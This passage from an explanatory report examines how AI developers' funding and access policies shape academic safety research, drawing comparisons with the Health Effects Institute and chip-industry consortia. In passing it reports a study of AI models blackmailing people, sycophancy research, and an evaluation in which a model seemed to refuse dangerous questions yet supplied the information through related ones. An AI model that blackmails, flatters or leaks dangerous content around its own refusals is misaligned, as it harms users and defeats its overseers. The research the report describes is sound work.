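
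The kind of support may influence which models academics use. A donated chip can run any model a researcher can download, while credits work only on the donor's service. Papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than similar papers to use a downloadable model. Part of the difference arose because these researchers used larger models. The difference was only 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance, among papers with complete information on the authors' countries. Researchers who already wanted to study closed models may have been more likely to apply for credits.

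None of these studies covers safety research alone. They suggest that direct funding is too small to explain the whole agenda, but that academics also rely on companies in ways that don't show up in a count of grants.

### OpenAI's mental-health grants

In December 2025 OpenAI announced up to $2 million for outside research on AI safety and well-being. A week earlier, its lawyers had argued that it was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused the company of buying a reputation for responsibility with studies too small to answer questions about AI's harms.

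Critics said the grants were too small, at $5,000 to $100,000, when the median research grant from the National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. They also said OpenAI was withholding the data researchers needed most, its records of how people use ChatGPT. Finally, they argued that studies too weak to reach a conclusion would create an impression of scientific doubt, which helps a company that wants to avoid liability.

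The money is small, since the full $2 million would pay for about three median grants from the institute. Matias and Epps also cite a precedent from 2019, when Meta gave six scientists $50,000 each to study Instagram and well-being. According to a later court ruling, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to change their work to limit its liability.

Small grants can produce conclusive research. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous replies to someone who mentions suicide, a researcher can write several hundred test conversations and have clinicians grade the replies. This would cost well under $100,000, and a bad result would be hard to dismiss. Finding out whether chatbots make suicide more common would require a different kind of study, with thousands of participants, a long follow-up and probably the company's records.

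The criticism about records is more serious than the one about money, because a larger grant would help a researcher recruit more people but would not let her see what they had asked ChatGPT. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be cautious about sharing these conversations, which are extremely private. Matias and Epps reply that a well-designed programme could protect users while giving researchers access.

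The grants also make it harder to argue that developer money has narrowed the research agenda, because they support a subject that company researchers had largely ignored. The topic was broad enough, but researchers may not have had the means to study it properly. SRC's professors, by contrast, could get enough money for a good study, but only on one of the listed research needs.

Accepting developer money can make research harder to do. Matias and Epps found in their own projects that grieving families who blamed technology companies would not talk to scientists funded by those companies. A professor who takes such funding could therefore be unable to interview the people she most needs to hear from, even if she has complete freedom to publish.

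Matias and Epps propose that AI companies spend 3 to 5 per cent of their research budgets on independent safety science. As university researchers in this field, they could benefit from that spending. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but it is a reason to treat their account of OpenAI's motives as an accusation rather than a finding.

### Does a grant give a developer political cover?

Even a useful and generous grant can have political drawbacks. A developer may point to the grant when critics ask for something more expensive, such as delaying a dangerous model. The developer may also take more risks if it believes that someone else is strengthening the world's defences.

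In 2026, OpenAI's charitable foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, and the two have almost the same board. If OpenAI releases a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the company could cite the grant as evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

Supporters of such grants reply that the world needs the warning system whatever OpenAI does, because other companies are also improving their models' knowledge of biology. The system would detect an attack earlier but not prevent it, so it gives developers little excuse to weaken their safeguards. Developers also have other reasons to keep those safeguards, including lawsuits and the threat of regulation. If charities left a danger unaddressed to keep political pressure on companies, people could die.

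These replies are convincing for work that protects people directly. They are less convincing for research grants too small for researchers to answer the question being funded, because the public gets little in return for any pressure the company escapes. Nobody can observe how much pressure the company would have faced without the grant, so the size of this loss is a matter of judgement.

### Publishing bad results

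Researchers funded by developers have published results that reflect badly on their funders, as in the blackmail study by Anthropic's fellows. SecureBio has a separate division that tests AI models, and the developer usually pays for the tests. In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering the $17.2 million grant, that division published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then provided the information by answering a closely related one.

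These cases show that developer money doesn't always silence researchers, but they don't show how often it does. Neither group worked at a university. The fellows' results also did not single out one company, and a fault that every developer shares is less embarrassing for any one of them. Anthropic's own staff have likewise published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

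Social media research offers a warning about method. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical standards in several studies of Meta's platforms. Meta's staff used ordinary or even lenient tests in research on benefits. When the company worked with outside academics on the 2020 American election, the team used a stricter test that adjusted for the number of outcomes it was checking. One result, a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform, passed the ordinary test but failed the stricter one, so the team did not count it as an effect.

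The stricter test was good practice, since a team that checks many outcomes will find some differences by chance. The problem was that studies of benefits and studies of harm were not held to the same test, so a reader of the election research alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

Company researchers have less protection than professors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google has said that she resigned. A university researcher who offended Google in the same way would keep her job but might lose her grant.

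### Losing access

A developer can also discourage unwelcome research by refusing access. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. They don't say how many of these agreements exist, and the public credit programmes work differently. But requiring approval before publication would restrict researchers much more than SRC's request to see drafts 60 days early.

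According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through APIs in the mid-2010s, but technology companies now restrict the data that researchers need to inform policy. An AI developer could likewise restrict access for all researchers at once, without singling out a critic.

Over time, dependence on access could influence who succeeds in the field. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study of social media papers, only 21 per cent of authors had company ties, but nearly all of those with six or more papers in the leading journals did. Company ties were rare in research on how the platforms work and unusually common in research on users who share false news. Companies would produce this pattern if they steered attention from their products to their users. It could also arise if they chose to work with successful academics who already studied users,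 and the researchers say they can't definitively show that companies redirected research.

Company ties are now common enough in philosophy to cause a similar dispute. O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, asked journals to require authors to disclose relevant industry ties, especially to companies that make AI products. A reply, *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, argues that academics have a conflict of interest in the opposite direction, because articles that criticise AI are easier to publish and grants reward people who find ethical problems.

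The reply is right that critics of AI also have careers to protect. But their rewards come from many journals, universities and grantmakers, none of which can cut off access to the models the critics study, as a developer can.

### When a finding delays the product

If a professor with SRC money discovers why solder cracks, the member firms can use her result to make better chips. But a developer that funds AI safety research may learn that its model is not safe to release, and then it has to delay the product, restrict it or knowingly take the risk. Developers therefore have more reason than chip firms to avoid certain questions.

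Developers also have a reason to ask questions that could reveal faults, because a fault may cost them more after release. Suppose a four-week delay would give a developer time to fix a serious fault but cost it $200 million. If the fault has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion in legal costs, the developer loses money on average by finding and fixing it, but it gains if the chance is one in three. In both cases, the fault may also harm the public in ways the developer doesn't pay for.

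This suggests that the research most at risk is on slow harms that are hard to trace to one product, such as loneliness or declining trust in the news. Developers should be more willing to fund work on faults that are cheap to fix or likely to lead to lawsuits. Companies have published few papers on misinformation, which fits this prediction but could have other causes.

As in the chip industry, a developer's rivals may welcome a finding that harms only that developer. They would be less pleased by evidence that a training method they all use is unsafe, which could delay every company's next model.

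### Do other funders solve the problem?

Safety researchers can get money from governments and philanthropists as well as developers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces funding for a research group founded in 2022, which hopes that having diverse funders will help it stay independent. A professor whose question doesn't interest Anthropic can apply to the UK AI Security Institute or a foundation. By contrast, when SRC's members agreed on silicon, researchers who wanted to replace it could seek funding mainly from the military.

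Alternatives to developer money are a real advantage, but they are less secure than they look. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, the share of computer science papers with public funding fell from 52.5 per cent before 2023 to 44.8 per cent afterwards. Philanthropic money for AI safety is also concentrated. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a co-founder of the largest philanthropic funder now works for one of the developers that its grantees evaluate. The source is a critical newsletter article rather than a careful study, and the co-founder's new job does not prove that the funder favours his employer. Still, donors that are listed separately may not be fully independent of one another.

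Separate donors may also have similar priorities. If a foundation and a developer both think that loss of control over AI is the greatest danger, a professor who wants to study AI in hiring may get money from neither. She would have a better chance with a public science agency or a foundation concerned with civil rights. The number of funders matters less to her than whether they have different priorities.

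Other funders also cannot give researchers access to closed models, so their money gives the most freedom to people who work on theory, law or open models, and the least to those who need to know whether a particular product is safe.

### Is research on current models short-sighted?

Chip firms could keep universities working on silicon and put off the search for a replacement because silicon kept improving. Safety researchers may have less time. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, a student who starts a five-year doctorate today could finish too late to influence it. Research on current models would then be the right priority, because it would produce results soon and would probably apply to the next systems. Developers could be right to favour it even if their reasons were commercial.

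The same argument supports research on released AI products, since hundreds of millions of people already have them. A short deadline is a reason to prefer quick results, but it doesn't favour alignment over misinformation or mental health. Evidence from real use might also reveal early signs of more dangerous behaviour that laboratory tests miss.

If advanced AI takes decades, or depends on methods very different from today's, the concentration on current models will look more like the chip firms' loyalty to silicon. *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) argues that companies have promoted large language models as the main path to human-level AI and dismissed the alternatives. The essay offers no measurement of its own, and the companies may be right, as silicon's supporters were for decades. But if they are wrong, safety methods designed for language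 models might be of little use on a different kind of system.

Developers' forecasts don't settle the matter. A company that says it expects powerful AI soon may attract investors, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate it. Outside funders must divide their money without knowing who is right. If 90 of 100 safety researchers already study current language models, the next researcher may do more good on a neglected problem, even if current models are the most promising subject overall.

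## Which funding arrangements protect both relevance and independence?

The arrangement with the best record lets funders help name the problems but keeps them from choosing the researchers or reviewing the results. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that funds air pollution research, has worked this way since 1980. Its sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency and the companies it regulates.

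A funder can keep up to five kinds of control: naming problems, selecting projects, seeing drafts, renewing funding and granting access to what researchers need to study. It can give up one and keep the rest, so a reform may protect a professor's choice of topic without protecting her right to publish. Reserving money for questions the funder didn't list protects topic choice, as does having an outsider select projects. Legal protection for people who test AI models helps protect both topic choice and publication. Longer awards do little for either unless the funder also gives up its power to cancel them.

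### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and EPA were on bad terms, and their rival studies settled little. Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), calls this "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. He recounts how EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives agreed to create HEI as a body whose results both sides could trust.

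The National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023) describes how HEI runs a study:

1. Every five years HEI writes a research plan, with advice from its sponsors, scientists and environmental groups.
2. A research committee holds a competition and chooses the projects. Nobody on it may work for EPA or the core industry sponsors.
3. HEI oversees the work and audits its quality.
4. The researchers write a final report on all their analyses, whether or not they found an effect.
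5. A separate review committee, which had no part in the study, checks the report and publishes a commentary with it.

Researchers can also publish in journals whenever they like, without HEI's input. The fourth step also protects readers, because if a team tried 20 analyses and published only the 3 that found no harm, HEI would still expect a report on the other 17.

EPA and the core industry sponsors must approve HEI's board, but the board then appoints both committees without consulting EPA or the sponsors. The sponsors can therefore influence HEI through its priorities and its board, but not through individual projects.

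| Control | SRC packaging call | HEI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming problems | Member firms | HEI, with advice from sponsors and others | UK AI Security Institute, which also accepts other questions |
| Selecting projects | Member-company advisers and SRC staff | Research committee with no sponsor employees | Separate panel and board, though funders may also score |
| Seeing drafts | SRC, 60 days ahead | Sponsors have no role before publication | Depends on funder and project |
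| Renewing money | Members, every year | Sponsors renew HEI's own funding every five years | Institute pays after reports on milestones |
| Granting access | Researchers can buy a chip | Researchers can measure the air | Developers control closed models |

Keeping sponsors at a distance may have made HEI's early work less useful to them. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reports that EPA considered at least 44 per cent of HEI's research highly relevant to current regulation and policy. GAO thought the research was high quality, but suggested that EPA and HEI talk more openly so they could agree on more projects. Still, EPA was getting $2 of research for each dollar it spent, because industry was paying too.

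### The air-pollution reanalysis

HEI's best-known test came from two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults and found a 17 per cent difference.

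In 1997 the EPA used these results to support new limits on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress scrutinised the studies' methods. Some reviewers suspected that the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking or lack of exercise. Some critics demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes an independent check that Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute (HEI) to organise. HEI's board appointed an expert panel under a former director of the National Cancer Institute. Through a competition, the panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team received access to the data. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions at the start,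 but a different panel reviewed the answers.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations. It found differences of 28 per cent in the Six Cities data and 18 per cent in the Cancer Society data, both slightly higher than the original figures.

The team then tried other assumptions. Adding factors such as physical activity and marital status made no important difference, but three other changes weakened the link between fine particles and deaths:

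- allowing for the fall in particle levels during the Six Cities study;
- including sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, in the Cancer Society analysis;
- allowing for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates.

The link held up in all three. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths. Greenbaum later told a National Academies workshop that HEI had confirmed the original conclusions. That is true of the main finding but leaves out these complications.

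The reanalysis is good evidence that a body with industry money can publish a result that some companies dislike. But it was not the hardest possible test. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the Six Cities findings would prove costly to the operators of fossil-fuel power plants, who were not HEI's core sponsors. Engine makers also stood to lose, though, because diesel exhaust contains fine particles.

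HEI maintained its position in 2009, when it published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society data. The analysis suggested that particles might cause many more deaths from heart disease than scientists had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

Sponsors have also suggested questions that did not produce reassuring answers. At their urging, HEI chose three teams to study the health effects of very low levels of fine particles, using data on about 100 million people in the United States, Canada and Europe. All three linked these levels to harm. HEI also published its study of nearly 90 older adults who breathed ozone under controlled conditions, which found few effects on the heart.

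### Criticism of the institute

Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, told the same workshop that a partnership like HEI would be a non-starter for the food and chemical industries. He said company documents obtained by his group showed that Coca-Cola and makers of highly processed food had promoted such partnerships to limit public policy and win over public bodies. His evidence concerns other industries, and HEI's rules are much stricter than those of many partnerships, but he is right to ask whether other companies would accept such rules. An executive from the drug company AstraZeneca said that firms in other industries had asked about his company's research policies and then rejected them because they wanted more say.

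Much of the praise for HEI comes from people with a stake in it. Greenbaum was its president, and GAO reported the opinions of officials at EPA and the companies, which were paying for the work. The reanalysis is stronger evidence because HEI published the methods and results, so critics could check them.

HEI also protects scientists' freedom to publish better than their freedom to choose topics. A scientist with an unusual question still has to interest a committee working from a plan that sponsors help shape. The plan can change quickly for an urgent subject. HEI's plan from 2019 and 2020 included nothing on COVID-19 and air pollution, but HEI soon funded several studies on the subject. A neglected subject that never becomes urgent is less likely to be added.

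The most immediate threat to HEI comes from its public sponsor, the EPA. According to the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), the EPA's grant for HEI's air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA contracts for HEI's separate energy research more than doubled, but that money doesn't restore the balance between public and industry funding in the air-pollution programme. HEI also spent more than it received, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

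In July 2025, EPA was also planning to close its scientific research arm, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration shuts down EPA's scientific research arm* (2025). The Health Effects Institute (HEI) lists that office among its supporters in *HEI Sponsors*. If EPA's support keeps shrinking, HEI will have to do less or rely more on the companies that fund it.

### Money for questions outside the list

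A funder can protect researchers' choice of topic by setting aside part of its budget for questions that nobody has listed. If SRC had reserved 10 per cent of the $13.8 million it offered in spring 2024, it could have paid for about four full projects of this kind, but its members would have lost as many projects on problems they wanted solved.

The US Air Force set aside funding for open competitions, in which applicants chose their own topics, and ran them alongside competitions on specified topics. The open competitions did more to produce technology the military would buy, so they made the programme more useful as well as less restrictive. SRC's seed gifts gave researchers less freedom, because applicants still had to name a listed need. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative reserved money for distant research, but the firms chose its directions.

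The same reviewers should not control both parts of the budget. If company engineers judge the unlisted proposals by how well they serve their employers, the professor with the hundred-year sensors will probably lose again. Outside reviewers cost money, and members may object to paying for research they can't direct. A reserve also doesn't protect publication, since a funder could let a professor choose any question and still demand to approve her paper.

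HEI has a different kind of reserve, an award for new investigators. Its six current projects all concern air pollution, and include studies of postpartum depression and of gut bacteria in young children. Such an award brings in new people, who may ask new questions, but it doesn't guarantee funding for questions outside the plan.

### Awards that last as long as a doctorate

SRC's fellowships of up to five years protect a student's training, but they don't give the student a freer choice of topic, because SRC awards them partly based on relevance to its goals.

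A longer award can protect publication if the funder can't cancel it. Suppose a student finds in her second year that a material her sponsor relies on fails in damp conditions. If her award is guaranteed for five years, she can publish and still finish her degree, but if it is renewed annually, she has to worry that publishing will end her funding, even if the contract allows her to publish. Her professor may worry in either case, because he will need another grant later.

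Funding projects for five years instead of three would mean funding fewer of them. At SRC's maximum of $105,000 a year, each project would cost $525,000 instead of $315,000, so the $13.8 million would pay for about 26 projects instead of 44. The funder would also find it harder to stop a project that was failing or had become obsolete, a particular concern in a field that changes as fast as AI. The funder could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the student's stipend for five years while leaving her free to change projects.

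### An intermediary that selects without the donor

An intermediary can protect researchers' choice of topics, as when OpenAI joined the UK institute's programme as a funder after applications had closed. In the next round, however, everyone will know who paid last time, and the institute may want OpenAI to give again. HEI reduces this problem by excluding sponsors' employees from its research committee and by taking money from both a regulator and industry.

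Independent selection and review are expensive. In the year to June 2025, HEI's main research programme spent $4.8 million on studies and about $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them. That is roughly 32 cents for every dollar that went to the researchers, excluding publishing and office costs. A small fund might find this hard to justify, although several small funds could share one intermediary.

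An intermediary protects researchers' freedom to publish only if its contracts secure that freedom. HEI's rules allow its researchers to publish freely, whereas limits on publication in the UK programme vary with the funder.

### A tax on company grants

Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, proposes that universities add a heavy charge to industry grants. Companies could still fund the topics they want, but universities would give the proceeds of the charge to different academics for research with no industry connection, particularly on subjects of public importance that companies are unlikely to fund.

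Suppose a university taxed each $100,000 company grant to a professor, taking $30,000 for a colleague whose subject interests no company. The colleague would gain some freedom to choose her topic, but the tax would not protect the professor's choice of topic or her right to publish the work funded by the remaining $70,000.

Kirkham does not name a university that has adopted the tax, and a university that adopted it alone might lose grants to others. Companies could also cut their giving or hire the professors as consultants instead. The tax would work best if many universities adopted it together, just as chip firms agreed to share the cost of research.

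Kirkham would also ban match funding, in which a university adds its own money to a company's grant. For example, a department might top up a small grant from Facebook to pay for a full doctoral scholarship, spending money on the company's topic that it could have spent on something else. By contrast, SRC's SPARC programme requires universities to contribute at least 20 per cent of the cost.

Kirkham also proposes that independent reviewers judge applications to companies without knowing who wrote them. This would help newcomers who have no friends at the company. But reviewers could not then assess whether a team could do the work, which both SRC and the UK institute consider.

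### Protection for people who test AI models

None of these measures helps a researcher whose account the developer can close. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. They suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

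The proposal would protect researchers' choice of topic, which fear of suspension can change. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may test milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, or study text instead of more provocative images. The proposal would also protect publication. Researchers unsure of the rules sometimes share a serious flaw only with close contacts, so other people never learn about it. This evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's team and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protection. It shows that the fear exists but not how common it is.

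Computer security offers a precedent. After years of legal threats against academics who exposed security flaws, the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The guidance covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close her account.

AI developers have been slow to offer more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's credit programmes still don't promise to keep good-faith researchers' accounts open.

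A safe harbour would have drawbacks for both sides. A university that approved accounts would have to check its researchers' identities and plans, and it would share the blame if one of them used a model to cause harm. The developer might be slower to stop a criminal who posed as a researcher.

It would not give researchers access to the models' internals either. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to systems that companies have already released, and a researcher who needs a model's internal activations would still have to ask the developer. Kirkham proposes that an independent body decide which academics get access to technology companies' systems, with safeguards for trade secrets. Until a law requires this, he wants conferences and journals to reject papers that rely on access other researchers could not fairly obtain. This would put pressure on companies to share access more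 widely, but until they did, journals would have to reject some of the only evidence about how closed systems work.
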